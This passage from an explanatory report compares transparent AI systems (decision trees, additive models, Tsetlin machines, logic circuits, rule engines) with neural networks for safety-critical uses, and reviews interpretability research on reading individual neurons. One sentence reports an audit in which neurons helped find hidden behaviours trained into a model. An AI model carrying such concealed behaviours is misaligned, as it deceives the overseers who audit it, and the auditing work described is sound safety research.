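- Some saw the weight of each feature (the "clear" model) and others saw only the inputs and the output (the "black box").

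The predictions were the same in every version. In the main design, participants first guessed what the model would predict for a flat, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

People who saw the clear model with two features were best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But they were no better at following the model when it would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see the weights corrected it less than people who could not. For example, the model overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it gave so much weight to bathrooms, which anyone looking at the clear model could have worked out.

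Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload makes people studying the model's weights pay less attention to the flat. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage disappeared when the researchers drew people's attention to the unusual features. This suggests that an operator may gain more from a warning about an unusual input than from seeing the model's formula.

Other experiments give readable models little more support. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), participants used explanations to try to judge which model was more accurate. The number of features had no detectable effect (estimate 0.02, 95 per cent interval −0.03 to 0.06), although the simplest method of explanation, a weighted sum, did best. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people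 more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Participants who priced flats for a small payment lacked the months of training that airline pilots get on their equipment. None of these experiments tested engineers who read a model for weeks before it enters service, which is what Caruana and colleagues did and what Rudin mostly has in mind. The results weaken vendors' common but narrower claim that showing users how a model works will help them catch its mistakes.

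### A condition that makes no difference

Even a careful reader can get the wrong explanation from a readable model. Decision trees are a common example of transparency, because anyone can follow the path from the first question to the answer. Here is the cargo-hold specification as a tree:

```
temperature above 80?
    yes → sound the alarm
    no  → smoke above 50?
              yes → sound the alarm
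              no  → stay silent
```

At 70 per cent smoke, the alarm sounds however hot the hold is. But when the hold is at 20 degrees, the tree's path is "temperature not above 80, smoke above 50, sound the alarm". A reader might wrongly conclude that the low temperature was part of the reason, perhaps as a sign of a cold, smouldering fire.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a way to detect redundant conditions. The method removes a condition from the path and compares the remaining conditions with every path that leads to the opposite answer. If they still contradict each of those paths, the removed condition was redundant. The tree has only one silent path, "temperature not above 80, smoke not above 50". The alarm's path contradicts it only on smoke, so the temperature condition can go but the smoke condition has to stay. A computer can run this check quickly, even on a large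 tree.

Checking for smoke first would not help, because the path for a hot hold without smoke would then include that irrelevant condition. With ten sensors, any one of which can set off the alarm, the longest path to an alarm has nine irrelevant conditions and one that matters. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that for some functions the irrelevant part of a path must be arbitrarily longer than the relevant part. They also found redundant conditions throughout trees built by standard learning programs and trees that others had published.

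This defect is fairly mild, because software can strip the conditions out. But the shorter explanation then comes from a second program that analyses the model after the fact. Unlike the post-hoc explanations Rudin criticises, this explanation is provably correct.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues compare models by how hard it is to answer such questions about them, assuming that every input is a yes or a no. For a given question, they call one kind of model more interpretable than another if a computer needs fundamentally less work to answer the question. The table gives their results for a decision tree, a weighted sum compared with a limit, and a neural network with several layers.

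| Question about one output | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs would have to change to reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Are these particular inputs enough to guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | As hard as proving a property of the network |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | Harder still |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give this output? | Fast | Intractable | Intractable |

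The network never does better than the other two, which supports the common view that networks are harder to explain. But trees and weighted sums each win on one question, so neither is simply the more interpretable. (Stripping redundant conditions from a tree is fast because it yields a set that cannot shrink further, which may not be the smallest possible set.)

Combining readable models can also produce a model that is hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that a computer can efficiently explain an ensemble of a few decision trees, but that explaining an ensemble of even a small, fixed number of weighted sums is intractable in the worst case. For models that add up separate scores, as Caruana's does, *Additive Models Explained* (2025) finds that only some explanations can be computed efficiently.

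### A complete trace can be too long

A person can read a decision tree with two questions in a few seconds. But if a knowledge base applies 2,000 rules to reach a decision, an engineer who spends ten seconds on each rule needs about five and a half hours to read the trace. Even after checking every step, the engineer may not know which few rules mattered or whether a small change in the input would change the decision.

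The alarm that copies the closest past record has a shorter trace, and its individual outputs are easy to explain because the engineer can go straight to the record it copied. But the alarm used that record only because every other one was further away, so with 50,000 records, a full explanation of the choice includes 49,999 comparisons. The system as a whole is hard to explain because there is no short description of when the alarm sounds.

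Mathematicians met an extreme version of this in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. A proof is a complete trace, since each step follows from earlier ones. Yet Landymore (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...* that mathematicians were still unpacking this proof because they found it nearly incomprehensible. A reader can check that such an argument is correct without learning why the result is true.

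The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were more hopeful about readable formats in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They imagine a bank whose program approves fewer and fewer black applicants for mortgages, although nobody has given it the applicants' race. They write that finding out why may be nearly impossible if the program is a complicated neural network, but that an auditor examining a decision tree may discover that it uses the addresses of people from poor areas.

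In the LessWrong post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices: (Maybe) the Best of All Possible Worlds* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn disputes the general lesson. 1a3orn argues that any system that can do what a large network does will be enormous, so the realistic alternative to a giant unreadable matrix is another giant unreadable system. A matrix has the same simple structure throughout, so a tool that researchers build for one part of a network often works on the rest, and on other networks. A vast program made of many different mechanisms might need a new tool for each.

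The two sides are thinking of models of different sizes. A mortgage decision may depend on twenty facts about the applicant, and a decision tree for it can be small enough to audit. The trees that engineers tried for aircraft collision avoidance took up as much as 100 megabytes and were still less accurate than a small network. One path through such a tree is short, but nobody can read the whole tree. 1a3orn's argument gets stronger as the task gets harder, but it depends on researchers producing tools for interpreting the matrices.

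### How far people can read networks now

Researchers have recently made progress on this. For years, most of them thought individual neurons were the wrong thing to study, because one neuron often seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks run out of neurons, so they pack unrelated concepts into the same one.

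In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that this explanation was mostly wrong, and blamed old network designs and weak tools. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, had helped to find some of the original evidence. When Cammarata retrained the image network on the same data with ordinary design improvements, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to between 99 and 100 per cent. The cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article.

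Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model. When a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, roughly 90 per cent of cases have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have often expanded their original function. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Cammarata presents this account as a working hypothesis and cautions that the percentages depend on what counts as one function and how much weak activity is included.

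In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result by a different method. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. But one neuron added the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and the other about the Gospel writer. Changing a fact in the model usually meant changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

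These findings undercut part of Landgrebe's case, his 2022 claim that labels on neurons do not help predict what a network will do. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested this claim with short written descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing a neuron with a simulation based on its description recovered 73 per cent of the recoverable performance lost by switching the neuron off.

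Certifying a network requires much more. Telling a passage about Colorado from random text is fairly easy, and a simulation that leaves out a quarter of a neuron's recoverable effect does not show what the whole network will output. Tigges and colleagues also describe strong activity much better than weak activity. Silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations for each piece of text increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent on average, but a safety assessor has to worry about the rare input on which the weak activations change the answer.

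The length of the trace is also a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, an engineer reading one label a second would need more than three days for a single token from the largest model.

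Narrower questions can have much shorter explanations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on one grammar task. But safety engineers rarely know in advance which narrow question will matter. Another LessWrong writer, testingthewaters (2026), recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers began interpreting networks partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits ordinary text may fail in those situations.

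Other researchers disagree about how much has changed. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings, and Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still understand little about how they combine, which Cammarata accepts is an open question.

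Two leading teams have stopped treating a full account of how models work as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 18 months, including investigating why models have misbehaved.

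### Who needs the explanation

Investigators have weeks to explain one event from a recorded input, so a complete trace suits them even if it is long. This gives readable systems a clear advantage, as the Ariane inquiry showed. Tools for reading networks may narrow the gap. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to detect it.

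An operator may have only seconds to decide whether to rely on a particular output. The flat-price experiments suggest that a formula can make that decision harder. For a pilot using a camera-based landing system, the warning "sun glare, position unreliable" is probably more useful than an explanation of how the system found the runway. A separate monitor can supply that warning for either a neural network or a symbolic system.

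A certifier has to assess flights that have not happened yet, so even good explanations of individual outputs are of limited use. The certifier needs statements that cover every input in the operating conditions, or an estimate of how often the system will fail. Proving such statements may require a verifier if the model is more complicated than a single decision tree. A label that correctly predicts a neuron's activity 95 per cent of the time is a statistical result that someone would have to justify. Reading a model can still help a certifier choose what to test, as the asthma graph would have.

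A person affected by a decision usually wants to know whether it was based on a mistake and what would have changed it. The top row of Barceló and colleagues' table covers a question close to the second, which can be answered quickly for trees and weighted sums if the person is allowed to see the model. In 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, whom a scoring program called COMPAS had rated as high risk. Rodríguez found a wrong answer on the assessment form but could not show how much it had raised the score, because the company that made COMPAS kept the weights secret.

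## How capable transparent learning systems are

The makers of COMPAS could defend its secret weights more easily if the weights made its scores more accurate than a formula anyone can read. They do not appear to. Rudin and colleagues used a program called CORELS to search for short rule lists in the public records of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It produced this list for predicting who would be arrested again within two years:

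```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male:              predict arrest
else if age is 21–23 and priors are 2 or 3:   predict arrest
else if priors are more than 3:               predict arrest
else:                                         predict no arrest
```

On those records, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, whose questionnaire has 137 questions. Both are right about two-thirds of the time. A formula that uses only age and the number of earlier convictions is equally accurate.

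Transparent models predict rearrest as accurately as opaque ones, partly because nobody predicts it well. Neural networks are much more accurate on photographs, speech and text, so a transparent system needs higher accuracy to match them there.

### Tables of measured features

A table of patients or loan applicants has a row for each person and a column for each feature, such as age or income. People chose each column because it means something, so a model can combine a few columns and stay readable.

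Most programs build a decision tree from the top down. At each step they pick the question that best separates the cases immediately, and they never revise that choice. This greedy method can miss good trees. Suppose an aircraft has two identical smoke sensors, and a fault light should come on when exactly one of them reads high. If each reads high half the time, independently of the other, the chance of a fault is 50 per cent whether a given sensor reads high or low, so a question about either sensor alone looks useless. The program may start with an irrelevant question, such as one about cabin temperature, that happens to fit the data slightly better.

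Looking two questions ahead solves this case. In an example from *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), this raised a tree's accuracy on its training data from 85 to 90 per cent. But the same work cites evidence from 1996 that limited lookahead usually produces trees of about the same size and accuracy as the greedy method, and sometimes worse ones.

Optimal methods guarantee the tree with the lowest score on a stated measure, such as the percentage of errors plus one for each end point. They can do this without trying every tree. If the best tree so far has 6 per cent errors and four end points, its score is 10. A tree with ten or more end points cannot beat that even if it makes no errors, so the program skips all such trees. Network verifiers use the same idea, called branch and bound. The search still becomes slow for deeper trees, because each extra level multiplies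 the number of possible trees. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) found that a program needs to search thoroughly only near the top of the tree and can be greedy near the end points. Their method runs orders of magnitude faster than earlier optimal methods, with a negligible loss in performance.

Additive models, the kind Caruana used for pneumonia, score each feature with its own curve and add the scores. A typical program adjusts one curve at a time to reduce the errors the other curves leave, and cycles through the features many times. The toy fire alarm, a neural network, is also an additive model because it adds a temperature score to a smoke score and compares the total with 10.

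However, a purely additive model cannot run the fault light. Suppose the total is zero when both sensors read low, and the light comes on above some limit. The light must be off at zero, so the limit is zero or more. One high reading alone must turn the light on, so each must add more than the limit. Two high readings then add more than twice the limit, and the light comes on when it should be off. Giving the pair of sensors its own negative score when both read high fixes this, which is why Caruana's model included some pairs.

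Very different models often fit the same table almost equally well, partly because of noise. If a model is right about 670 of 1,000 defendants, chance alone could easily have moved the result by 15 either way, so the test cannot separate it from models that score 66 or 68 per cent. Statisticians call the collection of nearly best models the Rashomon set. Rudin argues that when this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. Babbar and colleagues' method can compute sets of near-optimal trees, so a doctor or engineer can reject those that use a pattern like the asthma rule. But two models in the set can disagree about the same defendant, and a readable rule is then only one of several defensible reasons for the decision.

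A project at Tampere University in Finland compares three-rule classifiers with two ensembles of decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost. The project is recruiting companies to try its method. A random forest combines the votes of many trees. XGBoost builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. F1 is a score that falls if a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

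| Data | Measure | Three rules | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | Accuracy | 96.4% | 97% | 97% |
| German loan applicants | F1 | 60.7% | 59.4% | 58.9% |
| IBM employees who leave | F1 | 46.7% | 23.7% | 45.1% |

These are the developers' own figures on small datasets. The tumour data cover about 700 patients, so a gap of 0.6 points is about four people, and IBM invented the 1,470 employee records for teaching. The random forest may have done poorly in the last row because only one employee in six left, and a forest with its usual settings seldom predicts such an uncommon outcome. Lowering its threshold for predicting that an employee will leave might have raised its score.

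One of the tumour rules, "uniformity of cell size ≥ 3.5", is short and correct, but its developers misdescribed it. On the project's page they explain it as "a highly uniform cell size", but in this dataset higher numbers mean less uniform cells, which are more worrying.

Boosted trees are also no longer the only strong rival on tables. TabPFN, a neural network trained on a huge number of artificial tables, takes in a whole new table at once and makes predictions without further training. Its developers reported in *Nature* in January 2025 that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, it performed better in 2.8 seconds than an ensemble of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. The Tampere comparison leaves out TabPFN, so it does not show how much less accurate three rules are than the best method now available.

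### How a Tsetlin machine learns a rule

Classifying an image usually takes more than three rules. Tsetlin machines learn thousands of short rules and combine their votes. Ole-Christoffer Granmo, of the University of Agder in Norway, introduced them in 2018 and named them after Michael Tsetlin, a Soviet mathematician who studied simple learning automata.

The inputs must be yes-or-no features. Suppose an airline's cargo hold records have four: hot, smoky, humid and door open. In every recorded fire, the hold was smoky and the door was closed. Half of the fires were in hot holds, and half were in humid ones. When a hold was smoky with the door open, the smoke was always exhaust from a loading truck. The machine should learn the rule "smoky and door not open".

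Each of the four features gives two literals, such as "smoky" and "not smoky". A clause joins some of these eight literals with AND, so it matches a case only if every literal it includes is true. Each literal has an automaton, which is a counter that runs from 1 to 6 in this example. The clause includes a literal if that literal's counter is 4 or above.

Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026), in *torchtsetlin*, set out the feedback that moves the counters. For a clause that votes for "fire", it works like this:

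- If there is a fire and the clause matches, each true literal moves up one with probability 1/3, and each false literal moves down one with probability 2/3.
- If there is a fire and the clause does not match, every literal moves down one with probability 2/3. This loosens the clause.
- If there is no fire but the clause matches, every false literal outside the clause moves up one. This tightens the clause.

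The probabilities depend on a setting called specificity, *s*. A step up has probability (*s* − 1)/*s* and a step down has probability 1/*s*. In this example, *s* is 1.5. A higher *s* gives longer clauses.

Suppose the clause includes only "smoky" so far. The next record describes a cool, dry hold full of exhaust, with the door open. The record after that describes a real fire in a hot, dry hold.

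| Literal | Start | After the exhaust | After the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| not hot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **smoky** | **5** | **5** | **5** |
| not smoky | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| humid | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| not humid | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| door open | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **door not open** | 3 | **4** | **5** |

The clause wrongly matches the exhaust record, so the counters for the four literals that are false in that record go up. The counter for "door not open" reaches 4, so that literal joins the clause, which no longer matches exhaust. The fire record then changes some counters at random, and the last column shows one possible result. Over many fires, the counter for "hot" drifts down, because "hot" is true in only half of them and steps down are more likely than steps up. "Door not open" is true in every fire, so its counter only goes up.

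A full machine has many clauses for each class, half voting for it and half against, and it chooses the class with the highest vote total. During training, clauses get feedback less often as the total approaches a target, which leaves some free to learn other patterns.

The method can find rules that a greedy tree misses. Thambawita and colleagues trained a machine on the fault-light problem with ten irrelevant features added and 40 per cent of the training labels wrong. It recovered the two correct rules, which for the fault light are "first sensor high and second not" and "second sensor high and first not".

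### Circuits trained by gradient descent

A logic-gate network uses the same kind of yes-or-no inputs but learns the way a neural network does. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one. Two bits have four combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates, including AND and OR.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts numbers in small steps that reduce the error. It cannot choose directly between logic gates such as AND and OR, because no small steps lead from one to the other. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains that developers therefore replace each gate during training with a smooth formula, so that AND becomes *a* × *b* and OR becomes *a* + *b* − *a* × *b*. Each position in the network holds a weighted mixture of all 16 possible two-input gates, and training adjusts the weights. Afterwards the developers keep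 only the most probable gate in each position, which leaves a fixed circuit with no weights.

This last step can introduce errors. If a position ends up as 55 per cent AND and 45 per cent OR, the inputs 1 and 0 give 0.45 in training. In the finished circuit, that position is simply AND and gives 0, so later gates receive 0 instead of the 0.45 they were trained on.

Such errors build up across layers. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that adding depth reduced accuracy even with the special starting settings that others had devised. They trace the problem to the way each gate's choice is represented, and propose a representation a quarter of the size. Making the circuits wider has not helped much either. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* that when they added more of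 the small groups of gates that scan an image, the extra groups increasingly duplicated one another. Their measure of variety among the groups fell from 3.05 to 1.86 as the width quadrupled. Accuracy improved when they added gates that select different groups for different images.

*ResoLUT* (Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained neural network, the teacher, and replaces it one layer at a time with lookup tables, instead of training logic from scratch. Each table takes four bits as input and stores an output for each of the 16 possible combinations. Each new layer learns to reproduce the output of the teacher layer it replaces. The layers pass small whole numbers to each other instead of single bits, so a later layer can make a slight correction without starting again.

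### Small photographs

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, each belonging to one of ten categories, such as cats or lorries.

| System | Size | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One Tsetlin machine that scans the image | 2,000 clauses per class | 65% |
| Compact logic-gate network | 1.1 million gates | 72.6% |
| Several Tsetlin machines combined | – | 82.8% |
| Best logic-gate network trained from scratch | 61 million gates | 86.3% |
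| ResoLUT, 20 layers | 6.4 million tables | 95.6% |
| The neural network that taught it | 20 layers | 96.8% |

The Tsetlin results come from *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025), which reports that a single machine usually reaches 60 to 70 per cent accuracy. The compact network comes from *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* by Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026). Neural networks pretrained on larger image collections have exceeded 99 per cent since about 2020.

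Transparent systems come much closer to neural networks on easier images. Wang and colleagues' circuit correctly identifies 99.38 per cent of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, using 251,000 logic operations per image, and Thambawita and colleagues' Tsetlin machine identifies 99.11 per cent. Good neural networks reach about 99.8 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the best result in *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* (Shende, Helin and colleagues, 2026) is 90.49 per cent. A neural network had passed 96 per cent by 2017.

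With more categories, even the converted circuits fall further behind their teachers.

| Images | Teacher | ResoLUT | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 96.8% | 95.6% | 6.4 million |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | 83.4% | 78.9% | 18.6 million |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1,000 categories | 58.3% | 53.7% | 23.2 million |

The loss also grows with the depth of the teacher. On ImageNet it rose from 2.5 points at 20 layers to 4.6 at 56. These teachers are weak by current standards because their input images are so small. Networks given larger versions of ImageNet's photographs have exceeded 90 per cent accuracy since 2021. Four of the five authors work at Transcendent Logic, which develops this kind of circuit, but the comparison is fair because teacher and circuit were given the same test.

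A circuit of this size is too large to understand by reading it. Anyone can look up what one table does with four bits, but reading all 6.4 million tables in the CIFAR-10 circuit at one per second would take 74 days, and the reader still wouldn't know how the circuit recognizes a cat. The circuit is deterministic and has a fixed structure, which helps with timing, but it is no easier to interpret than the weights of its teacher network.

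Tsetlin machines keep more of their readability, but how much depends on the inputs and the number of clauses. A clause about a film review might be "brilliant and not boring", while a clause about a photograph describes the brightness of particular pixels. Shende and colleagues used 1,000 clauses for handwritten digits, 16,000 for clothes and 80,000 for recognising 40 features of celebrities' faces.

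Training can also go wrong. When Thambawita and colleagues ran an existing Tsetlin program on handwritten digits, its accuracy reached 97.5 per cent by the sixth pass through the data and then collapsed to 10.49 per cent, about as good as guessing. By default, the program restores its best version to prevent this, but the test rules did not allow that.

### Speech, energy and the claims of vendors

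Vendors of logic-based AI advertise its low energy use at least as much as its transparency. The energy claim is plausible because an AND gate is far simpler than a multiplication, but *TsetlinKWS* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that many comparisons use unoptimised neural networks. The paper presents a Tsetlin chip that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "left", along with silence and unknown words. It compares this chip with four specialised neural chips on the same data, adjusting the energy and area figures to one generation of chip technology.

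| Model on the chip | Accuracy, clean speech | Energy per decision (nanojoules) | Chip area (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsetlin machine | 87.35% | 191 | 0.63 |
| Ternary network | 90.6% | 89 | 5.56 |
| BC-ResNet | 94.3% | 48 | 2.15 |
| LSTM | 90.87% | 96 | 2.56 |
| Delta GRU | 89.5% | 101 | 0.78 |

The Tsetlin chip is the smallest, and it has the lowest result when Lin and colleagues multiply energy by the area of the part of the chip that makes the decision. But it is the least accurate and uses the most energy, even though it does by far the fewest logic operations. Its model takes up more memory than the neural ones, and fetching the clauses takes more energy than evaluating them. Background noise widens the accuracy gap. The Tsetlin chip's accuracy fell to 83.1 per cent when the speech was 100 times as powerful as the noise, while BC-ResNet still reached 87.6 per cent when the two were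 equally powerful.

This is the most readable of the larger systems here. It has 1,440 clauses with about ten conditions each, so an engineer could read them all in four hours at ten seconds per clause. But the conditions concern the loudness of narrow bands of sound at particular moments, and after reading them all the engineer may still not know why the chip confuses "go" with "no".

By contrast, Literal Labs, the British company that sells logic-based models, claims in *Anomaly detection MLPerf Tiny benchmarks with Tsetlin Machines* that its model ran 54 times faster and used 52 times less energy than the best published like-for-like result. According to eeNews Europe's *Literal Labs achieves 50x AI performance using Tsetlin approach*, the company took the measurements itself on an ordinary ARM microcontroller. The test involves detecting unusual sounds in machinery, which is useful in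 factories. The claim may well be accurate, because a general-purpose processor has no special circuits for neural networks, unlike the chips in Lin's table.

Literal Labs' *An engine for deep learning* advertises inference 54 times faster "than neural networks", without limiting the claim to one task and one processor. Lin's speech results show that the energy advantage, at least, does not hold everywhere.

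Some academic figures need the same care. *An All-digital 8.6-nJ/Frame 65-nm Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator* (2025) describes a chip that uses 8.6 nanojoules to classify each small image. The paper's 79 per cent accuracy for CIFAR-10 is an estimate for a larger chip that the researchers have not built.

The circuits compare better on speed. Fojcik and colleagues put a reduced version of ResoLUT on a programmable chip, where it classified 189,000 images a second with 90.04 per cent accuracy. A neural design on a different, smaller chip classified 910 images a second with 94.45 per cent accuracy. An aircraft camera produces perhaps 60 images a second, so the extra accuracy would matter more than the extra speed for landing.

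### Knowledge that people write down

Learning from data was not the first approach to AI that people could read. From the 1970s, engineers interviewed experts and wrote their knowledge down as rules. A rule engine is a program that applies such rules in sequence:

```
1. if smoke is high and the door is closed, suspect a fire
2. if a fire is suspected and the temperature is rising,
   confirm the fire
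3. if the fire is confirmed, release the extinguisher
```

In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts. High smoke and a closed door trigger rule 1, which adds the fact "a fire is suspected". If the temperature is rising, that fact triggers rule 2 and then rule 3. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a question, such as whether to release the extinguisher, and works back to the facts it needs. Either way, the engine can print the rules it used.

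MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used backward chaining and several hundred rules to identify serious infections and recommend antibiotics. Each rule had a degree of certainty. If two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties of 0.6 and 0.5, the second added half the difference between 0.6 and 1, giving 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed each treatment. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, against 62.5 per cent for the best of the human prescribers, who included Stanford's infectious disease staff.

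MYCIN, a transparent system, matched experts at a difficult task nearly 50 years ago. Hospitals never put it into routine use. A consultation meant typing answers for half an hour or more, and nobody had settled who would be liable for a mistake. MYCIN also depended on a doctor to examine the patient and turn the findings into words it could use.

XCON had more commercial success. From 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation used its forward chaining to choose compatible parts for customers' computer orders. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and estimates of the savings start at 25 million dollars a year. But it was hard to maintain because it grew to thousands of rules as the product range changed, and its engineers expected to change about half of them every year. Although each rule was readable, a new one could interact with any of the others.

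Cyc was the most ambitious attempt. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to give computers common sense, including facts too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. Its staff have entered millions of such statements over four decades, and the Cleveland Clinic used the system to help medical researchers search patient records. Cyc never became able to learn most of what it needed by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would. In Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, Asim Munawar of IBM says that encoding all human knowledge by hand "has been tried and failed."

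All three systems worked with symbols people had supplied, such as a lab result or a part number. Experts could not have written similar rules for a camera image.

### Turning a trained network into something readable

A network may have learned knowledge that the experts could not put into words, and several researchers have tried to extract it. The simplest way is to run the network on many inputs and train a decision tree to reproduce its outputs.

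The toy fire alarm shows why the tree tends to grow. Between 70 and 80 degrees and between 40 and 50 per cent smoke, the network sounds the alarm if the two readings add up to more than 120. On a graph, this boundary is a diagonal line. A tree compares one reading at a time with a limit, so it can only approximate the diagonal with steps. With one step it gives the wrong answer in 25 per cent of that square, and with ten steps in 2.5 per cent. Steps of the same size would number 100 if the network added three readings, and a billion if it added ten.

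Copying a network is harder when the tree controls something, such as a car, because one slightly wrong command can take the car to a position that never occurred in the network's own driving, where the tree has no example to copy. VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, lets the tree drive, records what the network would have done in each position the tree reaches, and adds those actions to the training data for a new tree. It gives the most weight to positions where a wrong action would have the worst consequences.

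VIPER's decision trees performed as well as the original networks at balancing a pole on a cart and at versions of the video game Pong. The trees were also simple enough to verify, and one was proved never to lose at a toy version of Pong. But the Pong trees received the positions of the ball and paddle as numbers, so they did not have to work them out from the pixels on the screen.

Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, build a decision tree from the connections inside a network. For each input, they trace the connections that contribute more than a chosen share of a neuron's total, then merge the resulting paths into a tree. Suppose a neuron receives 6, 3 and 1, and the cut-off is 20 per cent. The path keeps the 6 and the 3 but drops the 1. If the neuron activates only above 9.5, the 1 was decisive, yet the tree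 will treat cases with and without it alike.

They accept that clearer paths are less accurate, and that the work grows with the depth of the network. Despite the word "equivalent" in the title, they leave measuring how often the tree agrees with the network to future research. That rate is what matters for a safety case. ResoLUT in effect reports it, and shows that a conversion can keep most of a vision network's accuracy if the result doesn't have to be readable.

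### Language and open-ended work

In 2026, the gap in classifying small photographs is between one and five points if developers convert a neural network, and about ten points on CIFAR-10 if they train the logic from scratch. Each image in those tests shows one object. Landing systems and cars have to find objects in a wide scene, and there is even less evidence on that task. Thambawita and colleagues show a Tsetlin machine marking out the buildings in an artificial street scene, but only as an illustration, without comparing it to a neural network.

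The evidence is clearer for text. Shende and colleagues' Tsetlin machines classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 88.61 per cent accuracy, and sorted news stories into four topics with 90.38 per cent accuracy. XLNet, a neural language model from 2019, scored about 96 per cent on both tasks. On a harder task, recognising 28 emotions in online comments, the best Tsetlin machine had an average F1 of 37 per cent. BERT, another early language model, scored 46 per cent in 2020.

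These comparisons are not entirely fair to the Tsetlin machines, because the language models were pretrained on a vast amount of other text, while the Tsetlin machines were trained only on the examples in each dataset. But developers of a real product would take advantage of pretraining. The Tsetlin machines also receive as input only which words and pairs of words occur in a review. A clause that counts "hate" and "wrong" against a film would do so even in "I expected to hate it and was wrong", where the writer liked the film.

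Large language models do open-ended work every day, such as writing software or answering questions nobody anticipated. No transparent learning system has a published score on the tests developers use for these models, so the two can't be compared on such work. Intelligent Artifacts calls GAIuS general-purpose but has published no results of this kind. Cyc can reason through a question once someone has translated it into Cyc's formal language, and the obvious tool for that translation today is a neural network.

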